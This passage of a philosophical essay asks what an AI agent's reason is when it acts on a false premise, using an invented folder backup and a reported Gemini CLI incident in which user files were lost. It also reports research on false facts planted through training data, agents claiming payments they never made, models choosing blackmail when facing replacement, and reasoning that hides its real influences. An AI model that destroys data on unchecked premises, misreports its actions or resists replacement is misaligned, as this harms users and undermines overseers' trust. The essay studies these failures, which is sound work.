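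A model can therefore state a falsehood nearly every time someone asks and seldom use it as a premise. The earlier experiments by Slocum and colleagues had more success with varied documents that all took the false claim for granted. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the rate at which a small model accepted false facts also rose with the number of documents, from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, and then levelled off.

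Falsehoods that people actually spread can affect a model differently from a swapped capital. In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the misleading posts, which made up less than 2% of the training text, and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson. The answers often repeated the story without the inflated number, so a test for the number alone would have missed the effect.

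### When the model makes it up

*MIRAGE-Bench* defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, history or observations, so whether an action is hallucinated depends on the agent's context rather than on the world. If an agent deletes a folder because of a false log entry, its action is mistaken but not hallucinated, because it is faithful to what the agent observed. *MIRAGE-Bench* less convincingly treats all hallucinated actions as wrong. If an agent deletes a folder because it has invented a backup, and a backup happens to exist, the deletion does no harm, even though nothing in the agent's context supported it.

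To study such actions, the researchers collected runs in which agents had gone wrong and cut each one off just before the error. They then gave the context up to that point to about a dozen models and asked each for its next step. In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues, Mike and Mark, their new passwords through a chat program. Its click on Mark's name has failed, and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. An agent that assumes the click worked types Mark's password into Mike's chat.

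Across all such situations, the models hallucinated in roughly 26% to 44% of cases. The rate was highest, usually around half, on impossible tasks, such as filling in a field that the page doesn't have. These figures don't show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations likely to cause errors. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and another language model did the scoring, agreeing with human annotators about three-quarters of the time.

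Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, tried to provoke ten models into faulty tool calls, such as calling a nonexistent tool, adding an option that a tool didn't have or giving a value of the wrong type. When the models wrote their calls as free text, they made such errors in 13% to 57% of the tests. They rarely invented a tool when the interface restricted them to a fixed list, so how often models invent tools depends heavily on the software around them.

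Agents also invent things about their own past. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes agents in a simulated market that claimed to have made payments when they hadn't. A bank ledger would have shown this, and they had often looked at it recently. According to the paper, its data can't show whether the agents lost track of what they had done or misrepresented it. An invented past can also lead to new actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that undo correct work after a false accusation, but in one of its test cases nobody accuses the agent. The agent's own notes no longer match the record of what it did, and they give it a reason to change something that was right.

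### Why models invent things

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to pre-training. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. A model can't work these out and has to have seen them, often more than once. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pre-training.

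This doesn't explain why developers can't teach the model to admit ignorance afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so under this scoring it should always guess. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

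$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. Guessing at 30% confidence now loses 1.8 points on average, while answering at 90% confidence still gains 0.6.

The argument is about question answering, but it also applies to agents. If a test rewards an agent only for finishing its task, the agent gets no reward for reporting that a button doesn't exist, whereas carrying on occasionally succeeds. *MIRAGE-Bench* similarly suggests that training for open-ended conversation may encourage models to fill gaps with guesses.

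Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study that Goldstein and Levinstein draw on. They identified *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features represent being unable to answer, and these are active by default when someone asks a factual question. Others respond to familiar names and suppress this default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers basketball, but it declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they switched on the features for familiar names during the Batkin question, the model answered that he plays chess.

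The model can make the same mistake without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. On this account, recognising a subject and knowing the answer are separate processes, and a model can invent an answer when it recognises the subject but doesn't know the answer. The intervention on Batkin is good evidence that these features affect whether the model answers. But the evidence comes from one fairly small model, the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and a false claim about a user's disk may arise in some other way.

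Researchers have also looked for signs of invention in agents' tool calls. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the activations of three models at the moment they called a tool, and it detected bad calls with 73% to 86% accuracy. Activations thus carry some information about whether a call is sound, but "bad" here meant only that the call differed from a reference answer. Running the model several times and checking whether it was consistent was more accurate but took more computation.

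### Does the written premise do the work?

None of this shows that a premise the model writes down is what moves it. The same final error can arise in several ways. As *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out, an agent that reports a wrong figure may have accepted the first result it saw, checked it against further bad evidence, or found the correction and still drawn the wrong conclusion. To find out whether a written premise matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

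Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model continue to an answer. On some kinds of question the answer often changed, so the written reasoning was influencing it. On others the answer rarely changed, and the model would apparently have given the same one whatever it had written. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. The study tested 2023 models, which predate those trained specifically to reason at length.

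An inserted mistake can fail to change the answer simply because the model notices the mistake and ignores it. The inserted text is also something the model wouldn't have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) avoids these difficulties by removing a sentence, letting the model write many new continuations from that point, and comparing the results. In one test case, an AI agent discovers that it faces replacement and can blackmail the person responsible. Models that choose blackmail often write sentences about preserving themselves. Removing those sentences had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, so the stated reason apparently didn't drive the choice.

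Macar and colleagues also found that a model may write a deleted thought again a few lines later. So if an agent writes that a folder has a backup, and still deletes the folder after that sentence is removed, the premise may still have influenced the agent. To test this, one has to remove the claim every time it comes back. When the researchers did this, statements about what to do next were hard to eliminate, but removing them changed the outcome a great deal, while removing some other sentences changed it very little.

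In Yang and colleagues' experiment with unreliable tools, models sometimes wrote down a true premise but did not act on it. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two versions of the Qwen model. In the runs where these models passed on a wrong result from the arithmetic program, they had written that something was wrong with the result 88% to 96% of the time, and had written the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Someone reading only the reasoning would often have expected the model to give the right answer. Across all the models, only 4% of the final answers that repeated a false search or arithmetic result warned the user about it.

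A premise can also influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a hint in an exam question differs from a premise about a user's files. Still, finding "the folder has a backup" in a model's reasoning doesn't rule out that something it left out was responsible for what it did.

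### The folder that did not exist

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands on a computer. He asked it to move the contents of the folder he was working in to a new folder. The agent's command to create the new folder apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and ran commands to move the files there. Benj Edwards described the incident that month in Ars Technica, in *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes*.

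On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name. According to Gupta's reconstruction, each file took that name in turn and overwrote the one before, so only the last survived. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, the agent searched for the files without success. It then wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and said that it had misread its commands as successful.

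The agent acted as if the folder existed, and the case resembles the failed click in *MIRAGE-Bench*. But it isn't clear where the false premise came from. Windows prints an error message when it can't create a folder and nothing when it succeeds. If an error message reached the agent, the agent invented a premise that contradicted what it had observed. If nothing reached it, the lack of output was misleading, and a person at the keyboard might have drawn the same conclusion. Either way, trying to list the new folder's contents before moving anything would have revealed the mistake.

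The agent's apology doesn't settle why it moved the files. The agent wrote it after the files were gone, with the whole exchange in its context window, and anyone reading that exchange could have given the same explanation. A better test would be to restore the context to the moment before the first move command, replace the agent's statement that the folder existed with a clear error message, and run the model many times. If it stopped moving files, the premise that the folder existed had led it to move them. If it still moved them, it was following a plan that didn't depend on whether the folder existed.

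## What is the model's reason when it acts on a false premise?

Suppose again that a language-model agent writes "this folder has already been backed up" and then deletes the large folder to free disk space. Its motivating reason may depend on where this claim came from. Here are five versions of the case, one for each source of false premises and one in which the model makes up the claim and it happens to be true.

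- Mistaken user: the user writes in her request that she has backed up the folder, but she is thinking of a different one.
- False log: the agent reads a log in which the backup program recorded a success, although it copied nothing.
- False training: the agent sees a backup program on the computer, and it has learned from web pages that this program copies every folder. In fact the program copies only the folders a user selects, and she never selected this one.
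- Invention: the model makes the claim up, with no support from the request, the tools or its training.
- Lucky invention: the model makes the claim up in the same way, but the user's brother copied the folder to a spare drive last week. Nothing on the computer reveals this.

Suppose for now that the agent can take a claim to be true, that it wants to free space without losing any of the user's work, and that the claim about the backup is part of what moves it to delete the folder.

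The claim is only part of what moves the agent to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is usually a simplification to speak of *the* reason for which someone acts, because people act on several considerations together. Someone who vacuums early because she won't have time later is also relying on the fact that the house needs vacuuming today. Similarly, the agent relies on the disk being full and the folder being large, which are facts in all five versions. The table covers only the part of its reason that concerns the backup.

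| Version | Psychologism | Propositionalism | Factualism | Disjunctivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken user | Its belief that there is a backup, together with its desire to free space safely | That there is a backup (false) | Only an apparent reason, that there is a backup; possible fallback: the user said so | That there is a backup, which it merely believes |
| False log | Same | Same | Same apparent reason; possible fallback: the log lists a success | Same |
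| False training | Same | Same | Same apparent reason; partial fallback: the computer has a backup program | Same |
| Invention | Same | Same | Same apparent reason; no fallback | Same |
| Lucky invention | Same | That there is a backup (true) | Disputed: either the fact that there is a backup, or only an apparent reason | That there is a backup, which it merely believes; it does not act *because* there is one |

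Philosophers developed these views for people, so every entry extends their published views in a way they might reject. Some entries have close precedents. Ann misdirects Sam to Beech Street much as the mistaken user misleads the agent, and Maja's hallucinated rabbit resembles the invented backup. The nearest published case to the lucky invention is a hallucination that happens to be true, which Hornsby mentions in a note. For propositionalists, the nearest case to the invention is Singh's Alice, who believes, with no apparent support, that she is having an allergic reaction. The entries for the false log and the false training follow from the principles behind such cases.

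### Why the verdicts differ

Psychologists about reasons can give the same answer in every case because Davidson sets no condition on how the agent acquired the belief that forms part of its primary reason. A man who learned from his doctor that he is allergic to nuts and a man who got the idea from a dream may refuse the same cake for the same reason. The first man has better grounds for his belief, but those grounds are separate from what the belief leads him to do.

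This uniform verdict assumes that the agent has the belief in every version, but the evidence for that varies. Slocum and colleagues could implant false claims deeply by training but not by prompting, so the false training is the most promising version for psychologism. The invention is the least promising, because the model may have produced the sentence without any belief behind it.

Propositionalists also have a nearly uniform answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their dispute with factualists depends on which feature of reasons is central: that they can settle what someone ought to do, that they can explain things, or that they can serve as premises in reasoning. A falsehood can't settle what anyone ought to do or explain anything, but people often reason from falsehoods. An agent that writes out its reasoning fits the propositionalist view well, since it can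 use the claim about the backup as a premise whatever its source.

In the lucky invention, propositionalists have to say that the agent acts for the same reason as in the plain invention, but that this time the reason is a good one. That sounds too generous to an agent that made the claim up, but they can still call the agent reckless. Similarly, a driver who assumes the road is clear and pulls out without looking is reckless, even if the road is in fact clear and that is a good reason to pull out.

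For factualists, the four false versions are alike, because there is no backup and so no such fact for the agent to act on. They could disagree about the lucky invention. If a motivating reason is a fact that the agent believes and treats as favouring the action, the agent acts for a real reason, but only because the brother ran an errand it knows nothing about. If he had forgotten, the agent would have written the same sentence and deleted the same folder, but it would have had only an apparent reason. A factualist can accept this, since a belief can become true without any change in the believer. But it is hard to see how the backup could have *moved* the agent when it did not affect anything the agent wrote or did.

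A stricter factualist will require some link between the fact and the belief. Hornsby proposes that the link is knowledge, while Locke, in the dispute that *Knowledgeably responding to reasons* takes up, proposes an explanatory connection. The invented claim isn't knowledge, and the brother's errand doesn't explain it, so on either proposal the agent acts on an apparent reason. This is the better verdict, because whether a fact guided the agent shouldn't depend on something that had no effect on the agent. The agent is in an even worse position than the skater Edmund, who had the word of a normally reliable friend.

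In *The Formulation of Disjunctivism about ϕ-ing for a Reason* ("ϕ" stands for any action or attitude), Cunningham divides such cases into good and bad. In a bad case, the agent acts on a belief and treats what she believes as a reason, but doesn't act in the light of a fact. This can happen because the belief is false or because she lacks the right connection to the fact. On this definition, all five versions are bad cases. In a good case, an agent might read a reliable log and delete a folder because it has a backup.

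Cunningham distinguishes particular explanations from kinds of explanation. A strong wind explains why a tree fell, and an anaesthetic explains why a man's face is numb. These are different explanations of the same kind, since both cite a cause. Explaining that a wall is hard because it consists of bricks is a different kind of explanation. An opponent of disjunctivism can therefore grant that "because the folder has a backup" applies only in the good case, and still hold that the good and bad cases have the same kind of explanation. Cunningham thinks that earlier arguments for disjunctivism don't rule this out, and he offers a new one. The table relies only on what such an opponent can grant.

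### Is there a true fact to fall back on?

A factualist may want to say that a mistaken agent still acts for a real reason, and so look for a fact that misled it. It is a fact that the user said she had backed up the folder, even if she was mistaken, and that the log lists a success, even if the log is false. The agent read both and might cite either fact as its reason.

The case where the false premise comes from training is harder. It is a fact that many web pages describe the program as copying every folder, but the agent isn't considering those pages and may have no way to recall them. The agent is like an adult who learned a falsehood from a school textbook and has long forgotten the book. It does have the fact that the computer has the program, but this supports deleting the folder only in combination with the false claim about what the program does.

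When the model invents the backup, the only such fact available is that the model wrote the sentence. So a factualist who relies on the fallback has to treat an agent misled by a log quite differently from one that made the claim up, even if both do the same thing with the same confidence, while a factualist who relies on apparent reasons can treat them alike. The fallback fitted Othello badly too, and the case of the invented backup shows that it can't be a general answer to error.

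The folder's size and the full disk are still real reasons for the agent to delete it, as a factualist might object, but they would count equally in favour of deleting any other large folder, including one that holds the only copy of a thesis. Similarly, a landlord might clear out a flat because he needs it empty and has persuaded himself, on no evidence, that the tenant has moved out. His need for the flat is a fact, but it can't substitute for the tenant having moved out.

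Another objection is that models don't invent claims at random. Perhaps the folder's name is "Photos 2019", and the model produced the claim because people often back up old photographs. The name is a fact outside the model's own text, but it may have influenced the model without the model treating it as a reason. *Knowledgeably responding to reasons* describes someone who sorts chicks by sex and comes to believe that a chick is female because he unconsciously detects a pheromone. He would regard the pheromone as good evidence if he knew about it, but he doesn't hold his belief *on the strength of* that evidence, because the process that produced the belief bypassed his judgment.

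The folder's name might affect the model as the pheromone affects him. To test this, researchers could keep the name and add a message in which the user mentions that she has never backed up her old photographs. A model that treated the name as evidence should then drop its claim about a backup, since the name no longer supports it. If the model still makes the claim, the name probably just triggered it. Changing the name to see whether the claim disappears would be a weaker test, because it would show only whether the name had an influence.

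People can lack a fallback too, as Maja does when she hallucinates a rabbit. Hornsby says she is under the illusion that the rabbit's presence is plain to her, so there at least seems to be a reason for her to believe it is there. An agent that writes "this folder has already been backed up" may lack even an apparent reason, because it doesn't claim to have observed anything. Its claim is more like the hunch of the man who bet on Pegasus. If it also made up a log entry, its case would be closer to Maja's.

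### Why non-psychologists need beliefs too

Non-psychologists deny that reasons are mental states, but they still have to explain what makes a proposition a particular agent's reason. Their view may seem well suited to a system whose mental states are in doubt, because we could name the proposition that the folder has a backup as the agent's reason without settling whether the agent has beliefs. But we could name the same proposition whether the agent relied on it, rejected it or never considered it.

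According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require the agent to stand in some epistemic relation to her reason, and on one view she must at least believe it. In Cunningham's case of Cassidy and her promise, both sides of the dispute about psychologism already accepted that she must be in some such state. In his work on disjunctivism, Cunningham goes further and describes acting for a reason as a relation between an action and a cognitive state, though he holds that the agent is still motivated by what she believes.

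If the agent doesn't take it to be true that the folder has a backup, none of the entries in the table holds. Psychologists have no belief to identify as the reason, and propositionalists have a proposition but nothing connecting the agent to it. Factualists can't even say that the agent acted on an apparent reason, because an apparent reason has to appear to someone to be a reason. Disjunctivists can't apply their distinction, because it only covers cases in which someone acts because she believes something.

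Hornsby notes that there are reasons to doubt whether knowing something requires believing it, but she leaves the question open. If knowledge without belief is possible, an agent that read a reliable log might act on a fact without believing it. This possibility doesn't help with any of the five versions, because nobody can know a falsehood, and the agent in the lucky invention doesn't know that there is a backup either.

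A non-psychologist could instead require something weaker than belief. People sometimes treat a claim as true without believing it, as when a lawyer argues from her client's innocence although she suspects that he is guilty. Perhaps the agent treats the backup as real in the same way. But a claim that someone treats as true without believing it usually isn't their reason for acting. The lawyer's reason for seeking an acquittal isn't that her client is innocent, but more likely that he is entitled to a defence. Likewise, if the agent merely assumed that there was a backup so that it could finish the task, its reason for deleting the folder would be something like the user's request for space.

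The functional notion of a reason requires only that information play a certain role in producing an output, so it doesn't require belief. But it doesn't capture what went wrong with Othello, who was himself wrong about Desdemona. A system can rely on an incorrect entry in its data without taking any view about whether the entry is true, and then it's less clear that the system is wrong as well as the entry.

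Belief may not be enough either, since an agent could believe that the folder had a backup without having that as its reason. Cunningham sets aside agents who act on a belief without treating what they believe as a reason, and suggests that some actions of young children and animals may be like this. Singh's propositionalism also requires the agent to represent its premise as favouring the action.

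### What if the invented claim expresses no belief?

The assumption that the agent believed its claim is most doubtful when the model made the claim up. Suppose researchers restore the context window to just before the agent wrote the claim and run the model 20 times. The agent might delete the folder every time but give different justifications. In seven runs it writes that the folder has a backup, in six that the folder contains only temporary files, and in five that the user no longer needs it. In the other two it gives no justification.

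In that case the agent deletes the folder whether or not it makes the claims, so it looks as though it would have deleted the folder whatever it wrote. Defenders of psychologism then can't count a belief about a backup as part of the agent's reason, because on Davidson's account the belief has to cause the action. Singh can't count the proposition either, because the agent's representing it as favouring the deletion has to explain the deletion.

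The agent may still have acted for a reason. If it wanted to free space and believed that deleting its largest folder would do so, it had a complete primary reason without any premise about a backup. We have to drop the assumption that it wanted to free space *safely*. A proponent of psychologism would have to say that it acted for no reason only if nothing stable explained the deletion either, for example if the agent deleted a different folder in each run or sometimes deleted files when the disk was nearly empty.

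Now suppose that the agent's claims vary between runs and its behaviour varies with them. In 12 runs it writes that the folder has a backup and deletes the folder, and in the other eight it writes that it isn't sure and leaves the folder alone. The agent had no settled belief about a backup before it wrote anything. But in the 12 runs the claim affected what it did, and this looks much more like acting on a belief. The man who bet on Pegasus might have had a hunch about another horse if his morning had gone slightly differently, but he still bet on Pegasus because he believed it would win. A belief can be groundless and accidental and still be part of someone's reason, provided it lasts until they act.

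So if an invented claim varies from run to run, that doesn't by itself count against the idea that the agent had a reason. Whether the deletion depends on the claim matters more. Nobody can rerun a person's morning 20 times, so nobody knows how stable human reasons would be under the same test.

### Does the model come to believe what it has written?

A defender of psychologism may reply that even if the agent didn't believe its claim about the backup when writing it, it did by the time it deleted the folder. When the model writes the delete command, the claim is already in its input, just as a line from a log would be. Something similar can happen to people. A woman writes "gas bill paid" on a list as a plan for the week. She later finds the list, forgets that it was a plan, and doesn't pay because she believes she already has.

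*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) provides some support for this reply. Yang and Jia asked language models for things such as the name of a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", although its answer to a separate question about her birthplace showed that it had the information to rule her out. They then gave the model the original question followed by its wrong answer, and let it continue to see whether it would retract the answer. The three main models retracted at most about a quarter of these wrong answers, and on one set of questions two of them retracted less than 3%.

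To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated questions to distinguish the activations that follow correct answers from those that follow incorrect ones. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it was poor at predicting whether an answer was right but much better at predicting whether the model would take it back. They infer that a model has a momentary belief about the answer it has just given, and that this belief can conflict with what it otherwise knows.

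They also tested whether this state affects what the models do. They subtracted the average activations after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones to get a direction in the models' activations. Pushing the activations at the end of an answer against this direction made the models take back their answers more than 70% of the time, while pushing along it reduced the rate to almost zero. When pushed against it, the models also tended to keep writing and mention details that could expose the error, such as a person's birthplace.

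This momentary state functions partly like a belief, since it affects whether the model stands by a claim and whether it checks it. An agent in such a state about a backup would be less likely to look for one. But the probe measures activations after the answer is complete, so it can't show whether the belief caused the answer or resulted from it. Only a belief that resulted from the answer would support the reply about reading back. Levinstein and Herrmann's doubts about earlier belief probes may also apply here. The main experiments used small models, though the probe gave similar results on a much larger one. Yang and Jia also left out models that reason at length, which often take back what they have written. A made-up backup also differs from a wrong birthplace because the model's weights contain no information about the user's disk that the claim could contradict.

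*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) suggests a test that relies on behaviour instead. It defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after text has built up in its context window. For an action *a*, a query *x* and accumulated text *c*, the shift is a change in the probability of the action,

$$p(a \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(a \mid x, c)$$

where ∅ means that no text has accumulated. In the folder case, the action is the deletion and *c* can be the sentence about the backup. If the agent deletes the folder in 30% of runs without the sentence and 90% with it, the sentence has made a difference. If it does so in 90% of runs either way, reading the sentence back can't be what moved it. (Macar and colleagues' work suggests a precaution, which is to keep removing the claim if the model writes it again.)

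However, a change in how often the agent deletes the folder isn't necessarily a change in what it believes. Adding "the user is in a hurry" might also make it delete the folder more often, without giving it any view about backups. One would want to see whether the agent draws other conclusions from the sentence about backups. For example, it might tell the user that she can restore her files, or look for the backup when she asks for a deleted file.

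If the reply succeeds, the case of the invented backup becomes much like that of the false log, with the model's own text in place of the log, and psychologists can keep their uniform verdict. Reading back helps factualists less. They can now point to a true fact, that the transcript contains the sentence, but that fact is a decent reason only if the agent seldom writes such things without support, and an agent that makes up backups is unreliable about them. The woman with the gas bill has a decent reason to think she has paid, because she usually writes "paid" on her list when she has. The agent would probably also give the backup as its reason, not its own sentence, just as Sam would mention the café and not his own belief.

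### The missing folder in the Gemini CLI incident

In the July 2025 incident, Google's agent tried to move a user's files to a new folder and lost nearly all of them. The verdicts depend on whether the agent received an error message after its command to create the folder. If it did, it invented the false premise, and a factualist could cite only an apparent reason. If it didn't, the case is closer to the false log, and a factualist could cite the fact that the agent saw no error.

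Either way, a psychologist would cite the agent's belief that the folder existed and its desire to do as the user asked. A propositionalist would cite the false proposition that the folder existed, and a disjunctivist would add that the agent merely believed it. All three answers hold only if the agent did believe it.

The folder's existence is a less natural candidate for a motivating reason than the backup was. The consideration that favoured moving the files was the user's request, which he had in fact made. The move made sense only if the folder existed, but people rely on countless such things without considering them. Someone who walks into a room relies on the floor. If it gives way, her belief that it was sound helps to explain why she walked in, but few people would call it her reason. Similarly, the agent may have moved the files because the user asked it to, and taken the folder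 for granted. It may not even have assumed that the folder existed, since an agent can work through a list of commands without keeping track of whether each one succeeded.

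## What depends on which view is right?

The views describe what moved the agent in the Gemini CLI incident differently, but a user who has lost her files might doubt that the difference matters. She would want to know whether the agent lied to her, who should be held responsible for the loss, and whether to trust the agent again. We can test whether a view of reasons affects these questions by imagining two people who disagree only about which view is right and asking whether they would give her different answers.

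### Is the dispute only about the word "reason"?

Suppose two engineers investigate the deleted folder. They agree that it had no backup, that the agent treated the claim about a backup as true, and that this claim led it to delete the folder. One reports that the agent's reason was that the folder had a backup, while the other reports that this was only an apparent reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether this kind of disagreement is merely terminological. It accepts that there is nothing wrong with using different labels for the same thing, but says the substantive issue is whether "reason" expresses one notion in different contexts and, if so, which feature of reasons is essential to that notion.

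If there is no single notion of a reason, each engineer can define the word. If there is one, the conclusions people draw from the word in one context should carry over to others. Someone who reads that the agent had a reason may infer that something counted in favor of the deletion. The second engineer accepts this inference and avoids the word because the conclusion would be false, while the first rejects the inference. The choice therefore affects what a reader may conclude from the report, unless both reports also state that there was no backup.

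This covers only factualists and propositionalists. Psychologism raises a further issue. Cunningham found that its defenders and opponents also disagree about whether being rational is a matter of responding to demands of coherence among one's own mental states. This disagreement is substantive. Suppose an agent has written, without evidence, that a folder has a backup. It could restore coherence by acting on the claim or by giving it up, so if coherence were all that mattered, nothing would yet favour looking for the backup. A defender of psychologism could add that a sensible agent also believes it should check unsupported claims, so coherence would require it to look. Cunningham would presumably answer that the agent should be concerned with the user's files, not with how well its beliefs fit together. But a developer can train an agent to check such claims without settling which side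 is right.

### Did the agent lie or make a mistake?

Suppose that after the deletion the user asks whether she can get her photographs back, and the agent says the folder has a backup. Whether this is a lie depends on what the agent believes. Researchers at Anthropic define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. They note that the everyday notion is narrower, because it typically involves an intention to deceive. The table applies their definition to the case where the folder has no backup.

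| What the model believes | It says there is a backup | It says there is no backup |
|---|---|---|
| There is a backup | Honest mistake | Lie that happens to be true |
| There is no backup | Lie | Honest and correct |
| Neither | Unsupported guess | Lucky guess |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduced a test of honesty, makes the same distinction. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when its response differs from its belief. Earlier tests of honesty measured whether models gave correct information, so a model could score better just by knowing more.

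To apply the distinction, testers need to find out what a model believes. According to Scale AI, which developed MASK with the Center for AI Safety, each test pairs a prompt that gives the model an incentive to say something false with up to three neutral prompts about the same matter. Testers treat the model's answers to the neutral prompts as its belief. In 27% of the tests, the developer's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Those tests need no neutral prompts because the model already has the facts.

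Anthropic used MASK in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.7. Mashable (2026) reproduces charts from the card that separate two kinds of honesty. One is whether the model tells users when they are mistaken. The other, measured by MASK, is whether it contradicts its own stated belief when a user pushes it to. Anthropic reports factual accuracy and "hallucinated input" separately, with moderate improvements in both. So in the card, a false statement is dishonest in the MASK sense only if it conflicts with what the model says when nobody is pushing it.

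Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published the same month, adds a category that fits the bottom row of the table. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, lists truthfulness (asserting only what one believes) separately from calibration, which includes not guessing when confidence is low. A model that makes up a backup, neither believing nor disbelieving that it exists, would fail at calibration without having lied.

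MASK's method is harder to apply to an invented backup than to a fact the model learned in training. Testers can ask about the capital of France in a fresh conversation, but a fresh conversation contains no information about the user's disk. In the original conversation, the agent's claim about the backup is now part of its input and may determine its answer. Testers could instead restore the conversation to the point just before the agent made that claim and ask, neutrally and many times, whether the folder has a backup. If the model usually answers that it doesn't know, the claim was probably a guess. The method also has a limitation that different prompts wouldn't fix, which is that it counts a model as mistaken if it gives the same false answer with and without pressure, even if its activations encode the truth.

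The views of reasons make no difference to any of this, since they all leave open what the agent believed. Whether the agent lied in the everyday sense also depends on why it made the claim. A defender of psychologism might say that it wanted the user to stop asking questions and believed that mentioning a backup would achieve this, while a non-psychologist might say that its reason was that mentioning a backup would stop the questions. Investigators would test both descriptions in the same way, by making it clear that the user had no more questions and seeing whether the agent still made the claim. Ward and colleagues used this kind of test on GPT-4. So the choice between the views changes only the wording of the explanation. The theory of belief matters far more, because on a theory that denies beliefs to language models, the agent neither lied nor made an honest mistake.

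### Can a false belief excuse the agent or its operator?

A nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the vial. She ought not to have given it, but few people would blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what someone ought to do relative to all the facts from what she ought to do relative to what she knows or believes. The two may differ, and the second is more closely tied to whether she is rational and whether she is to blame. This explains why few people would blame the nurse, who acted wrongly relative to the facts but not relative to her beliefs.

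A false belief excuses an action only if the action would have been acceptable had the belief been true, and only if the person wasn't careless in forming it. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful doesn't excuse him, because killing her would have been wrong even if she had been. A nurse's belief that a vial held the right drug wouldn't excuse her if she hadn't bothered to read the label.

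Defenders of each view can accept both conditions. They disagree only over how to describe the nurse's reason. However, factualists could mislead people when they fall back on true evidence. In the case of the mistaken user, they would say the agent deleted the folder because the user said she had backed it up. That makes the loss sound like the user's fault. But whether the agent should have checked is a separate question, which depends on how easy it was to look for the backup and how much she stood to lose.

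An excuse also makes sense only for someone who could otherwise be blamed. In *Justifiability and AI*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu write that machines generally have no readily discernible motivations and are only useful or not useful. If this is true of the agent, a false premise can't excuse it, because it couldn't be blamed in the first place. The source of the premise still matters because it shows what to repair. If the agent relied on a false log, the backup program needs to be improved, but if the agent made up the backup, the agent itself needs to be changed.

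The people who build and use such systems can be responsible even when they have an excuse. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, understands responsibility as *answerability*, which is a matter of being someone whom others can intelligibly ask to give reasons for her conduct. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if

- she caused it, and
- she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

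Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver can protect himself from blame by showing that he took proper care, but Kiener argues that he must still answer to the family. It would be callous to tell them that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

Kiener extends this to AI with an imagined crash. Carol designed software that speeds up a car when its sensors find the road clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. In Kiener's view, each of them must answer for the whole crash, not just a share of it, although one may have a stronger obligation to answer. He thinks the difficulty with AI systems is that so many people are responsible for what they do,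 whereas many philosophers worry that nobody is.

Dan and Carol are in a similar situation to the user who wrongly said she had backed up her folder and the developer who let the agent delete it without checking. The developer is answerable because she had an obligation to protect users' files. Whether she is also to blame depends on *her* beliefs. She may have believed that the agent would check for a backup first, which would excuse her only if the belief was reasonable. That belief is less reasonable now that researchers have collected many users' reports of agents destroying their files.

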